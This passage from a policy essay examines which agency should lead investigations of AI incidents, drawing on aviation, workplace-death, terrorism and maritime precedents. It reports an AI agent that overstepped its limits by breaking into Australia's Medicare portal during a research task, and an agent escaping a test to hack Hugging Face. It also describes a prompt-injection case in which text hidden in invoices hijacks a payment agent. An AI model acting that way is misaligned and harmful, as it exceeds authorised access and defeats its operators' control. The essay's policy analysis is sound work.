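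The safety agency needs guaranteed access to evidence after it hands over the lead. The U.S. Code's duty to exchange "appropriate" information is vague enough to allow the kind of refusals that NTSB investigators met on Long Island. Under the European Union's better rule, the safety investigator must have "immediate and unlimited access" to evidence and be able to use it, even when a judicial authority seizes it. An AI rule should adopt the EU wording, with a narrow exception for details that would identify an informant or expose an undercover operation.

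### Containment and safety warnings

The bank's engineers and the government's cyber responders should keep working to stop the agent when leadership is transferred. They should log each step so that investigators can later distinguish their changes from the agent's. If copying a server would take ten minutes and the agent is doing little damage, they should copy the server first. If the agent is spreading to other companies, they should shut it down and accept the loss of some evidence.

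Detectives may instead want to keep the agent running, because it could lead them to the thief. The official in charge of containment should be able to refuse. One compromise would be to cut the agent off from real customer files, give it fake ones, and watch who collects them.

The safety agency should also keep its power to warn others. Under Article 17 of the European Union regulation, air safety investigators must recommend urgent preventive action at any stage of their inquiry. A recommendation never creates a presumption of blame under the regulation. The police should also have to pass on any evidence that supports a warning, to avoid a repeat of the TWA 800 case, in which an ATF report was withheld.

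The police need a chance to protect their case. They might get four hours to object to details in a draft warning, but they should not be able to stop the warning itself. After the bank incident, the safety agency could tell other banks that text hidden in invoices can hijack payment agents, and explain how to block the attack, without naming the supplier, the outside server or the stolen account.

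The developer may also want to warn its customers. The NTSB lets manufacturers do this during a crash investigation if they first submit a written draft and get the lead investigator's permission. After a transfer, this permission should still come from the safety agency, since it knows best what customers need to fix.

### What a witness risks by talking

An engineer at the bank who gave the agent too much access may not admit it once a prosecutor is involved. The aftermath of a 1996 air crash showed that this problem can be serious.

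On May 11, 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people aboard. The NTSB found that a fire had started among improperly handled oxygen generators in the hold. SabreTech, a maintenance company, had removed them from another ValuJet aircraft. In 1999 the federal government indicted SabreTech, the first time it had indicted an aviation repair station after a crash. According to AVweb's *Criminal Liability in Aviation*, Florida prosecutors also charged the company with 110 counts of third-degree murder and manslaughter.

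A federal jury convicted SabreTech on nine counts, eight for mishandling hazardous materials and one for failing to train staff. The jury acquitted two employees, and a third fled before trial. The judge fined the company $2 million and ordered it to pay about $9 million to victims' families, EHS Today reported.

The Eleventh Circuit then threw out the eight hazardous-materials convictions because the regulations SabreTech had broken were issued under a different statute from the one prosecutors had used, according to ELR's *United States v. SabreTech, Inc* (2001). In *United States of America v. Sabretech, Inc* (2001), the court wrote that the repair station's staff had "committed mistakes". It let the training conviction stand but ordered a new sentence, as FreightWaves' *Appeals Court Rejects SabreTech Convictions in ValuJet Case* reported.

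The prosecution affected the safety inquiry long before the trial. FBI agents took extensive notes at the NTSB's public hearing, according to Aviation Week's *While the U.S. attorney for the Miami area*. Campbell told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that the Board had to negotiate with potential defendants before that hearing. Because prosecutors could have used direct statements, the Board got some information secondhand, "diluted through hearsay".

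Kenneth Quinn, SabreTech's lawyer, told the same subcommittee it was now "borderline malpractice" not to tell a client at risk of prosecution about the right to silence. Quinn had an interest in criticising the prosecution, but Campbell described a more serious case from outside aviation. In 1999 a pipeline in Bellingham, Washington, ruptured and exploded, killing three people. A criminal investigation began immediately, and more than a year later the NTSB still had not interviewed most of the key people who had been operating the pipeline.

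Other testimony suggests the damage is not inevitable. Lewis said witnesses in his district had not gone silent, and that prosecutors had worked out protection for those who needed it. He said prosecutors had entered both the ValuJet case and another air crash case after the NTSB finished its work, although Campbell said the FBI could arrive much earlier. Campbell also said aviation witnesses rarely refused to answer, and called their cooperation "remarkable". The worry was that witnesses would become less cooperative as lawyers learned from ValuJet.

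Workers who cooperate with investigators can save lives quickly. Marshall Filler, a lawyer for repair stations, described two accidents in which six to eight workers told investigators what they knew, and the Federal Aviation Administration warned the industry almost immediately. An AI engineer's account could be just as useful if other companies are running the same system with the same mistake.

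### The limits on compelled testimony

Under the Fifth Amendment, a person can refuse to give testimony that might help convict him. The NTSB can ask the Attorney General to approve immunity and then compel the witness to talk. But Campbell explained that the Justice Department first has to work out how its criminal case will proceed. That may take months, while a safety agency needs the answer in the first week.

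Immunity can also damage a prosecution. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors may not use compelled testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness. Oliver North, a White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity in 1987. An appeals court later set aside his convictions because his televised testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. If detectives read an immunised engineer's statement, they may have to prove that all the evidence they found afterwards came from another source.

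Airline and pilot groups told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that Congress should automatically protect what witnesses tell safety investigators. Robert Warren, who represented the airlines, compared this to police disciplinary inquiries. Under the Supreme Court's *Garrity* decision, prosecutors can't use statements that officers make under threat of losing their jobs, but they can use independent evidence.

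Lewis feared that automatic immunity would lead to long court fights. Campbell worried that the NTSB might discover late in an inquiry that it had protected someone who had destroyed an aircraft on purpose. In an AI case, a saboteur could volunteer a full confession to the safety agency to keep it out of court.

A narrower protection for voluntary statements would reduce both risks. Prosecutors could not use a statement against the person who made it, but they could follow leads from it and use existing logs or messages. Lying to the investigators would remain a crime. Congress would have to bind state prosecutors too, since Florida brought its own charges after the ValuJet crash. An engineer's lawyer would prefer full immunity, so the Attorney General should still be able to grant it to a few essential witnesses.

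The safety agency should also keep its interviews separate from the material it gives the police. In the European Union, the duty to share information about suspected interference does not automatically cover witness statements. A court or another competent authority can order disclosure of only what is strictly necessary, and only if the benefits outweigh the harm to current and future investigations. The police would get the bank's logs at once but would have to justify getting the engineer's interview.

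Interviewers must tell witnesses which rules apply. The NTSB tells witnesses that they may have a representative and that their statements are public, partly because some witnesses have later claimed that the Board forced them to talk. An AI safety agency should give every witness the same written warning, and a new one if another agency takes the lead.

### Mandatory incident reports

Laws increasingly require AI developers to report incidents, and prosecutors could use those reports against them. American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so they generally can't refuse to file a report on the grounds that it might incriminate them. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but that exemption doesn't stop prosecutors from obtaining them.

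The employee who writes the report has a personal privilege against self-incrimination, though it is unclear how much it would cover. In *California v. Byers* (1971), the Supreme Court upheld a law that required drivers to stop after an accident and give their names and addresses. An AI incident report may require a much fuller account of who did what, so an employee would have a stronger objection than the driver did.

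If reports are fully usable in court, companies will probably have lawyers write them and include as little as the law allows. But a company could try to shield damaging facts by putting them in a report if nobody is allowed to use it. Congress compromised in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which bars anyone from using a required report as evidence in court but lets the government use the information to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the incident.

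A similar rule would suit AI. Prosecutors could not show the jury a developer's report that its agent had escaped, but they could use the report to find the account records and show the jury those records.

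## How leadership is handed back

Three weeks after the police take the lead at the bank, the supplier's email provider finds that nobody stole a password. The supplier's bookkeeper had logged in from a hotel, typed the odd line as a note about receipts, and forgotten it. No evidence now links a hostile person to the incident, and other banks are still running the same AI agent. The safety agency should get the lead back, but it may not know about the finding because the email provider told only the detectives.

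A handoff rule needs separate terms for returning the lead, because the agency in charge normally decides for itself when it has finished and has little reason to say so. Returning the lead means giving up first claim on the evidence and perhaps admitting a mistake, while keeping a quiet case open takes little effort. Events also rarely force the decision. A suspicious fact prompts someone to ask for a transfer, but nobody has to act when weeks pass without another one.

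The US transport statute has no procedure for returning leadership. A British protocol on deaths at work has one, as did an American plan for terrorist attacks that is no longer in force.

### Deaths at work in England and Wales

When a worker dies in an accident, the police and a safety regulator may both want to investigate. The regulator is often the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers workplaces such as factories, building sites and farms. HSE's *Work-related Deaths* is the current version of a protocol that dates from 1998, and its signatories include police chiefs, prosecutors and regulators. One investigating body takes "primacy", which means the lead, while the others continue their own investigations.

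The police lead whenever they suspect that a "negligent homicide" may have caused the death. This mostly means gross negligence manslaughter by an individual or corporate manslaughter by an organisation. British police can therefore take the lead because of extreme carelessness, whereas the American transport rule leaves such cases with the NTSB. HSE also prosecutes safety offences itself, so a worker who fears prosecution gains less when HSE takes over than he would if the NTSB did. An AI rule should not copy either feature, but it could borrow much of the procedure for returning the lead.

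*Work-related Deaths Protocol* (2022), a practical guide for investigators, says the regulator should take the lead "as expediently as possible" if it becomes apparent at any stage that the police are unlikely to find enough evidence to prove one of these offences. The police don't have to rule out a crime first. To prove gross negligence manslaughter, prosecutors need conduct that was "truly exceptionally bad", and a single mistake rarely qualifies, so the police can sometimes hand over a case after initial enquiries.

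A return works roughly as follows.

1. Within three months of the death, the police, the Crown Prosecution Service and the regulator review the case together. If they find no evidence of a negligent homicide, they agree how and when the lead will pass.
2. Both sides record the change in a handover document.
3. The police hand over statements, photographs, notebooks and physical evidence. If they have to keep something back, they must tell the regulator that it exists.
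4. The police and prosecutors work with the regulator to explain the decision to the suspect and the family.

If the police keep the lead, the guide recommends further joint reviews, where necessary, on the first and second anniversaries of the death. Each agency also gives the others the names of two layers of managers above its lead investigator, so that someone can escalate a stalled case.

The police can take the lead back later. A regulator that finds new evidence of a homicide offence should share it with the police, who decide whether to resume the lead, with advice from prosecutors if they need it. The police may also resume the lead after an inquest finds that someone was unlawfully killed. When they do resume it, the regulator has to prepare its own handover document. Being able to take the lead back probably makes detectives more willing to hand over a case.

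It is hard to tell how promptly the police hand back the lead. HSE aims to complete 80 percent of its investigations of deaths within twelve months of taking primacy, and HSE (2026) reports that it did so in 80 out of 96 cases, or 83 percent, in the year to March 2026. A fatal case can therefore spend two years with the police and still count as on time, whereas for accidents without a death the twelve months start on the day of the incident. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* describes the lead as passing when the police decide not to press charges, which could be much later than the guide recommends. An AI rule should also measure the time under police leadership.

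A long police role can still be justified. In February 2016, part of Didcot power station collapsed during demolition, killing four workers. Nearly ten years later, the police and HSE were still investigating jointly. They had collected 2,839 statements and analysed more than 6,500 items of evidence (Haines, 2025, *Didcot Power Station collapse investigation to conclude next year*). Prosecutors have since charged two companies with corporate manslaughter and five people with offences including gross negligence manslaughter (Yakutina, *Fatal Didcot Power Station collapse leads to criminal charges*). The first court hearing is due in February 2027.

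The protocol's signatories aim to bring any prosecution within three years unless circumstances are exceptional. A rigid three-year limit on police leadership might have weakened the Didcot case before prosecutors were ready, although it is unclear which agency led for most of that time. The charges don't show that the investigation had to take a decade.

### From the FBI to FEMA

The American plan covered both the investigation of a terrorist attack and who managed the response to it. In 1995 President Clinton signed Presidential Decision Directive 39 (PDD-39), which set out counterterrorism policy. Six agencies later turned it into a working plan, the United States Government's *Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (2001). Several of Clinton's agency heads signed the plan shortly before George W. Bush took office, according to Government Executive's *Agencies adopt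 plan to fight domestic terrorism* (2001).

Under the plan, the FBI led "crisis management", which included stopping an attack and investigating it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) led "consequence management", which included protecting public health, restoring services and helping victims. Both kinds of work could go on at once, but the FBI was the single lead agency for the whole federal response until the Attorney General formally transferred that role to FEMA.

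The Attorney General had to make the transfer, after consulting the heads of both agencies, once there was a determination that:

- the relevant law enforcement goals had been met;
- no further immediate threat existed;
- federal crisis management was no longer necessary.

Before standing down, the FBI's commander at the scene had to tell senior officials from the other agencies and confirm that they agreed. A FEMA official then took over as the government's manager at the scene.

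This was much clearer than the FBI's departure from the TWA 800 hangar. A named official had to decide to change the lead, and the word "shall" meant the Attorney General could not keep the FBI in charge once the conditions were met. FEMA was also ready to take over, because its staff worked inside the FBI's joint operations center and followed the crisis response from there. An AI safety agency could similarly keep a few engineers with the police team after a transfer.

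The plan's weakness was that it set no deadline for the determination. FEMA's director had a right to be consulted but could not force a decision, and the Attorney General, who oversees the FBI, was hardly a neutral judge of whether it had finished. The phrase "law enforcement goals" was also vague. It could mean stopping a second bomb, which the FBI might do in days, or convicting the bomber, which could take years. The first reading fits better, because the plan listed catching and prosecuting the attackers seventh among its eight priorities, after saving lives and restoring essential services.

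The Bush administration soon dropped the arrangement. Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5, issued in February 2003, treated crisis and consequence management as a single function and made the secretary of homeland security responsible for coordinating it. The Attorney General kept "lead responsibility for criminal investigations of terrorist acts" under the directive, as quoted in FEMA's *Terrorism Incident Law Enforcement and Investigation Annex* (2004). The National Response Plan replaced the 2001 plan in December 2004 and was replaced by the National Response Framework in 2008.

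Since 2003, the homeland security secretary and the Attorney General have each had a permanent role, and neither has to hand the overall lead to the other. The 2016 cyber directive divides work in a similar way. Permanent roles avoid the problem of getting the lead back, but they do not determine which investigator goes first when two need the same server. A rule for AI incidents that shifts investigative priority from one agency to another would still need a way to return it.

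### Four ways to bring the lead back

| Device | Who has to act | What happens if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry unless renewed | The agency that wants to keep the lead | The lead returns | Renewals can become routine |
| Periodic review by an outsider | The reviewer | The lead stays | The reviewer relies on the lead agency's files |
| Request by the safety agency | The safety agency | The lead stays | The safety agency may not know what the police have found |
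| Automatic return on a named finding | Whoever makes the finding | The lead stays | Nobody may be obliged to make it |

An expiry date is the only one of these devices that returns the lead if no one acts. English coroners follow a similar rule. If prosecutors ask a coroner to pause an inquiry into a death because they may charge someone with homicide, the coroner must pause it for at least 28 days. If prosecutors need longer than the coroner has allowed, they have to ask again. The coroner is independent of the police, so this is a stronger check than the six-month limit on FBI preliminary investigations, which an FBI supervisor can extend.

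A 90-day limit would have made the FBI ask for five renewals during its sixteen months in charge of the TWA 800 inquiry. An outside reviewer would probably have approved the first, in October 1996, when much of the aircraft was still on the seabed. The fourth would have been due in July 1997, a month after the FBI told the families it had found no evidence of a crime.

An outside reviewer is better at noticing that a suspicion has slowly faded. In the British three-month review, the prosecutors are only partly outsiders, since they advise the police on the same case, but the regulator also takes part and can argue for leadership to be handed back. Three months is too long for most AI incidents, because dozens of companies may be running the same faulty model in the meantime.

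Letting the safety agency request the lead makes use of its engineers, who may be the first to see that a software fault explains the whole incident. The request should go to the neutral official who settles disputes over transfers, because the police would otherwise be judging their own case. That official should have to answer within, say, five days. After a refusal, the safety agency should need new evidence to ask again, or the two agencies could spend more time arguing than investigating.

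Automatic return could be the fastest way to hand leadership back, but it works well only if the finding that triggers it is easy to check. "The FBI no longer suspects an attack" is a poor trigger, because only the FBI can make that finding. "Every fact that linked a person to the incident has turned out to be wrong" is much better, because the written determination lists those facts. For the Hugging Face break-in, a suitable finding would have been that the agent came from OpenAI's test and that an independent reader of the test's instructions found no order to attack Hugging Face.

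An AI rule should combine most of these. A transfer could expire after 30 days unless the neutral official renews it after hearing both agencies. The safety agency could ask for the lead back at any time, and would regain it within a day if none of the linking facts held up. Thirty days is a rough guess at how long detectives need to trace an account through several companies, so the agencies should revise it after their first few cases.

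The rules would also need to require the police to tell the safety agency promptly about anything that undermines the determination. At the bank, the detectives would have to pass on the email provider's discovery, and the safety agency would take back the lead the next day. The detectives could keep their own case open, and the preservation notice should stay in force until prosecutors release the evidence. The agencies should announce the return publicly, so that engineers and their lawyers know which agency is now asking the questions.

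### Why the two thresholds should differ

The formula for a transfer compared the harm from a wrong transfer, F, with the harm from a missed attack, M. It left out the disruption from changing the lead, which occurs whether or not the change is right. Investigators have to brief their replacements, witnesses have to meet new interviewers, and companies have to send records to a different office. Let c be the harm from this disruption, and let p again be the probability of an attack.

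Suppose the safety agency has the lead.

- Keeping it there has an expected cost of p × M.
- Moving it to the police costs (1 − p) × F + c.
- Moving it is cheaper when p is greater than (F + c)/(F + M).

Now suppose the police have the lead.

- Keeping it there has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F.
- Returning it to the safety agency costs p × M + c.
- Returning it is cheaper when p is less than (F − c)/(F + M).

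With F = 1, M = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the lead should go to the police when the probability of an attack rises above 1.5/2.5, or 60 percent. It should return when the probability falls below 0.5/2.5, or 20 percent. Without a switching cost, both thresholds would be 40 percent. A thermostat might similarly turn the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20, so that the boiler doesn't start and stop every minute.

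The gap between the two thresholds prevents the same kind of waste in an investigation. Suppose new clues move the estimate from 35 percent to 45, back to 35, and to 45 again. With a single threshold at 40 percent, the lead would change hands three times, although the evidence hardly changed. Each change does half as much harm as missing an attack, so the three together would do 1.5 times as much. With thresholds of 20 and 60 percent, the lead would stay with the same agency.

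Between the thresholds, whichever agency already leads the case keeps it, so the same evidence can lead to different results. In the worked example from July 2026, the estimate fell to 54 percent after the first clue. At that point, either the FBI or a safety agency would have kept the lead if it already had it. Victims of an AI break-in usually call the police first, so under a rule with no stated default, who leads could depend on that call for weeks.

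Congress should therefore name the safety agency as the default lead, even when the FBI hears about the incident first. On the first day, neither agency has done much work, so c is close to zero and the 40 percent threshold is still a reasonable guide for giving the police the lead. The requirement for a specific fact linking a person to the incident would still apply. The gap should widen only as the agencies build up interviews, files and working relationships that are hard to replace.

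Only costs that arise even when a change of lead is correct belong in c. If F already includes the weeks that engineers lose to the change, adding those weeks to c counts them twice and makes the gap too wide.

### Whether a wide gap protects mistakes

Critics could fairly object that this arithmetic keeps bad transfers in place. Suppose the police take the lead when the estimated probability of an attack is 65 percent, and the estimate then falls to 30. Nobody would give the police the lead at 30 percent, yet they keep it. They also control some of the evidence that could lower the estimate further.

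The problem gets worse if the switching cost grows with time. If c rises from 0.25 to 0.75 as the detectives build up knowledge of the case, the threshold for a return falls from 30 percent to 10 percent. If c reaches 1, the same as F, the threshold is zero, and under the formula the police would stay in charge even when everyone was certain that there had been no attacker. An agency could strengthen its claim to the lead by keeping poor records, because they would make it harder for another agency to take over.

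The best reply is that the gap reflects the real disruption of changing the lead, which the agencies can reduce. In Britain the regulator investigates from the start and receives the evidence with a written handover, so a change of lead should disrupt less work. If similar preparation cut c to 0.1, the thresholds would be 44 and 36 percent. The lead would then return soon after the evidence shifted, and the earlier guide of 40 percent for a transfer would be nearly right.

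The agencies bear the burden of switching leaders, c, once, but the harm from having the wrong leader can build up for as long as the inquiry lasts. If an inquiry has long enough left that both kinds of harm double, to F = 2 and M = 3, while c stays at 0.5, the thresholds move to 50 and 30 percent. An official deciding whether to renew a transfer should therefore ask how much work remains. Late in an inquiry it may be better to let the police finish, but early on a return is often worth the trouble.

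This reply fails if the police refuse to share what they have, because the switching cost then stays high and the safety agency cannot show that the evidence has changed. The neutral official should ignore any switching cost that the lead agency caused by withholding files or failing to keep an inventory. For agencies that have prepared properly, a workable test would be to return the lead once an attack is clearly less likely than the alternatives, which means a probability of roughly 35 percent. At each renewal, the police should have to explain why the evidence still puts the probability above that level, since they know their own case best.

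## When the lead passes to defence or intelligence agencies

Suppose someone really had stolen the bank supplier's password, and detectives traced the thief to a foreign intelligence service. They can't arrest him, and the server that received the customer files is in a country that ignores American court orders. An intelligence agency might be able to watch that server, and a military unit might be able to disable it. Officials should usually let either one lead only the operation that needs its special capabilities, while civilian agencies keep the investigation and decide when the operation ends.

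### How this differs from a transfer to the police

When the FBI leads, it works toward a possible trial. Agents need a judge's warrant for most searches, and any defendant can later challenge the evidence. Intelligence agencies collect information for the government, and armed forces try to stop an enemy. Either may finish its work without publicly explaining what happened.

American law gives the CIA no police, subpoena or law enforcement powers, so it could not force the bank to hand over its logs, though it can spy abroad. If authorized, US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, can secretly break into and disable foreign computers in response to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power.

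Much of the evidence would be classified. Since 1980, federal judges in criminal cases have been able to let prosecutors give the defence a summary in place of a secret document, but a safety agency has no such procedure for its reports. If an intercepted call proved that a foreign service had planted the line in the invoice, the agency's engineers would need security clearances to examine that proof. Other banks would have to accept the conclusion without seeing the reasons.

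Secrecy could also delay safety warnings. When an American agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, officials from several departments weigh whether to tell the maker or keep it secret for use in spying. An AI agent may escape from a test through such a flaw. A safety agency would want every company to fix it that day, while an intelligence agency might want to use it against the same foreign service. The safety agency should therefore keep the power to issue warnings after this kind of transfer too.

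Public review is also weaker. Congress's intelligence committees do most of their oversight in private, and the Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records. A company or country that an intelligence agency wrongly blames may never learn what the evidence was, whereas a defendant can contest a wrongful charge in court.

### What the American military may do at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to willfully use the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to execute the law, except where the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. The penalty is a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The Act doesn't cover the Coast Guard, which has its own law enforcement powers, and it generally doesn't cover National Guard troops under a governor's command. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president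 use troops against a rebellion, or to enforce federal law when obstruction makes ordinary enforcement impracticable.

A related statute, 10 U.S.C. 275, requires rules that keep service members from taking a direct part in searches, seizures, arrests and similar activity unless another law allows it. Neighbouring sections let the military share information, lend equipment and give expert advice. A Cyber Command specialist could therefore explain to FBI agents how malicious code works, but she could not search the bank's servers for evidence without other legal authority.

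Congress made a narrow opening for emergencies in 10 U.S.C. 282. The Attorney General may ask the Secretary of Defense for help in enforcing the federal laws against biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction. The Secretary may provide it if both officials jointly determine that an emergency exists, and if the Secretary determines that helping will not adversely affect military preparedness. The emergency must involve a weapon of mass destruction that seriously threatens American interests, and it must meet all of these conditions:

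- civilian expertise and capabilities are not readily available to counter the immediate threat;
- the Defense Department's special capabilities and expertise are "necessary and critical" to countering it;
- enforcement of those laws would be "seriously impaired" without the help.

Military personnel may then operate equipment to monitor, contain, disable or dispose of the weapon. They generally may not arrest anyone, take a direct part in searching for or seizing evidence, or collect intelligence for law enforcement. The main exception is when immediate action is needed to protect human life and civilian officers cannot take it.

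The section does not transfer the lead, because the military acts in support of the Justice Department. It also would not cover most AI incidents, because a computer program is not a weapon of mass destruction under these laws, however much damage it does. If someone used an AI system to help make a nerve agent, the section could apply to the nerve agent but not to the AI system. Its structure would still suit an AI rule, because it requires two officials to agree and limits the military to tasks that civilians cannot do.

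### How agencies change the lead at sea

A ship that stops answering its radio may have a broken radio or hijackers on board. The Coast Guard, the Navy, the FBI and the State Department may all have some claim to deal with it. President George W. Bush approved the Maritime Operational Threat Response plan in 2006 so that they could settle quickly who leads. The full plan is not public, but officials have described its main features. Agencies must consult one another if any of the following is true:

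1. A specific terrorist or state threat exists, and an American response is or could be imminent.
2. More than one agency has become substantially involved.
3. The responding agency lacks the capability, capacity or jurisdiction to deal with the threat.
4. That agency could not deal with the people, property or legal cases afterwards under its own authority.
5. The threat could harm American foreign relations.

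A permanent coordination center arranges the calls. The agencies share what they know, agree on the outcome they want, and choose a course of action and a lead agency. In choosing the lead, they consider existing law, the desired outcome, how serious the threat could become, which capabilities the response needs, who has ships or aircraft nearby, and who has authority to act. They try to reach consensus and take disputes to more senior officials. They can change the lead in later calls.

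In April 2009, Somali pirates held the captain of the *Maersk Alabama*, an American cargo ship, hostage in a lifeboat. The agencies coordinated their response under the plan. The Navy carried out the rescue, in which snipers killed three pirates, and the Justice Department prosecuted the fourth in New York. Each was the obvious agency for its task, and leading the rescue didn't make the Navy responsible for the trial.

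A rule for AI incidents could copy the plan's early consultation and its practice of changing the lead agency from one task to the next. Most of the criteria for consulting concern capability and consequences, so agencies can consult before anyone has proved who controls a ship. But the plan has no published standard of proof for changing the lead and no published deadline. A new AI safety agency would also have little influence over decisions made by consensus with the Pentagon and the FBI.

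### What "moderate confidence" means

Evidence that a foreign state is responsible often comes from intelligence agencies, which use their own terms for uncertainty. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in its current form in 2015, assigns a range of probability to each of a set of phrases. The last column of the table below compares these ranges with the rough guide of 40 percent for a transfer to the police.

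| Phrase | Probability | Above 40 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | No |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | No |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unclear |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Yes |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Yes |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Yes |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Yes |

When an official reads that a foreign role is "unlikely", the chance could be 25 percent or 44 percent. If a transfer depends on a threshold within the range that such a term covers, the official should ask the analysts whether their estimate is above or below it.

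Confidence levels describe the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement, not how likely the judgement is to be true. In published intelligence estimates, high confidence generally means that the information is of high quality or that the question allows a solid judgement. Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but its quality or corroboration falls short of what high confidence requires. Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated. Under the directive, analysts should not put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

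"Moderate confidence" therefore does not correspond to any legal standard, from suspicion to proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An analyst can have moderate confidence that a state was probably responsible or that it probably was not. Agencies can also reach opposite conclusions. In 2021 the FBI had moderate confidence that the COVID-19 pandemic most likely began with a laboratory-associated incident. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural exposure to an infected animal more likely, though with low confidence. A judge who treated the FBI's moderate confidence as proof would have decided a question on which the intelligence agencies still disagreed.

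Confidence still matters to a transfer, because it suggests how easily new evidence could change the estimate. Suppose two analysts each put the chance of a state role at 60 percent. One has matched the intruder's servers, working hours and code to earlier operations, and the other is relying on a single informant. Both estimates are above 40 percent, but the informant's story might be disproved tomorrow, so waiting a day is more useful in the second case. An AI rule should require the probability and the confidence level separately, along with the specific facts linking the state to the incident.

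### What a government must prove before it hits back

Taking the lead in an investigation and attacking another country's computers are separate decisions. Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a country's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". The International Court of Justice held in its 1986 *Nicaragua* judgment that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, and that scale and effects matter. An AI-run operation that shut down hospitals and killed patients might qualify. International lawyers generally do not regard spying alone as an armed attack.

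Nobody has settled how strong a state's evidence must be before it responds to an attack with force. In 1987 and 1988 the United States attacked Iranian oil platforms after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. In 2003 the International Court of Justice found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and decided that this was not enough. The court did not name the standard it was using, and one of the judges, Rosalyn Higgins, criticised the omission. In 2001 the United States told the Security Council it had "clear and compelling" information about al-Qaeda's role in the September 11 attacks. Some scholars prefer a clear and convincing standard, while others ask what a reasonable government would have believed at the time. American and British government lawyers have both said that a state has no legal duty to publish its evidence before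 it responds.

The earlier formula gives a reason to set the bar higher than for a transfer to the police. If acting against the wrong country would do four times as much harm as failing to act against the right one, the threshold is 4/5, or 80 percent, which is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely" in the intelligence directive. A government facing a second, deadlier attack might reasonably accept a lower threshold, but the finding that gave police priority over the bank's logs would be far too weak to justify disabling a foreign power station.

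### Australia: a government as the victim

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent hacked into the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents that a minister tabled in parliament. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It broke into the portal after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had not accessed personal information, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister*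 (2026).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) describes the breach as the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after searching billions of past training and test runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tips. Staff saw the message the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI safety institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

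OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. A few days later, it disclosed another hack into an Australian government agency, ABC News (2026) reported.

Suppose an Australian analyst had found the intrusion in June, before OpenAI did. She would have seen someone try one government health agency, move on to another and take non-public data. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence agency, has reported that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea target Australia and its allies (The Straits Times, *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*, 2026). A foreign state would have been a sensible first guess, but it would have been wrong. Having a government as the victim would have made that guess more tempting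 without adding any evidence of who was responsible.

It would also have been wrong to blame the United States just because OpenAI is American. A state is generally responsible for a private company's conduct only if it instructed, directed or controlled that conduct, and no public evidence suggests that the US government did. A defence force would have had no enemy to deter or foreign operation to disrupt.

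Australia's Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency in the defence portfolio, was investigating the breach, according to *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026). But the civilian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the government's review, with the directorate as one of its partners. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* attributed the incident to a non-public model's "mis-aligned activity" and asked the review to make recommendations on roles, responsibilities and escalation pathways. The case suggests that a government can use its intelligence agency without putting it in charge, although the harm was small and the agent was no longer inside the portal when the work began.

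The Australian government did not release the findings of the civilian-led inquiry, although it accepted all 18 of the inquiry's recommendations in November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Other governments running similar portals can therefore read Australia's plans but not the inquiry's findings.

One recommendation asks officials to consider a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models' harmful conduct. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare breach. If that offence existed, police would have more reason to investigate the next similar incident, and Australia would need to decide whether police should also lead the response. Another recommendation asks the government to consider mandatory reporting deadlines, which would address the clearest failure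 in this case. OpenAI took about a month to send its email, the central agencies did not hear about it for more than a week after that, and a different lead agency could not have helped until it was notified.

### When a defence lead would make sense for AI

Intelligence agencies should join the response as soon as a foreign state is involved, but that involvement alone does not justify putting defence in charge. For example, the Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude in 2025 was spying on companies and governments. Inside the United States, the FBI leads counterintelligence, and the intelligence agencies support it under the 2016 cyber directive. Defence should lead only if the state is causing or about to cause serious harm, such as by using AI agents to shut down a power grid, and the military can stop it at the source.

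Theft of a model is a harder case. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) considers a foreign actor stealing a powerful model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and warns that this could significantly undermine the government's ability to respond. The FBI should investigate how the thief got in, while intelligence agencies look for the copy abroad. The theft alone is a poor reason for military action. Officials will be tempted to destroy the copy in the first few hours, when it may be the only one, but they could rarely be sure that the thief had made no others. The case for military action is stronger if they know where the copy is running and have good evidence that someone is about to use it to cause serious harm.

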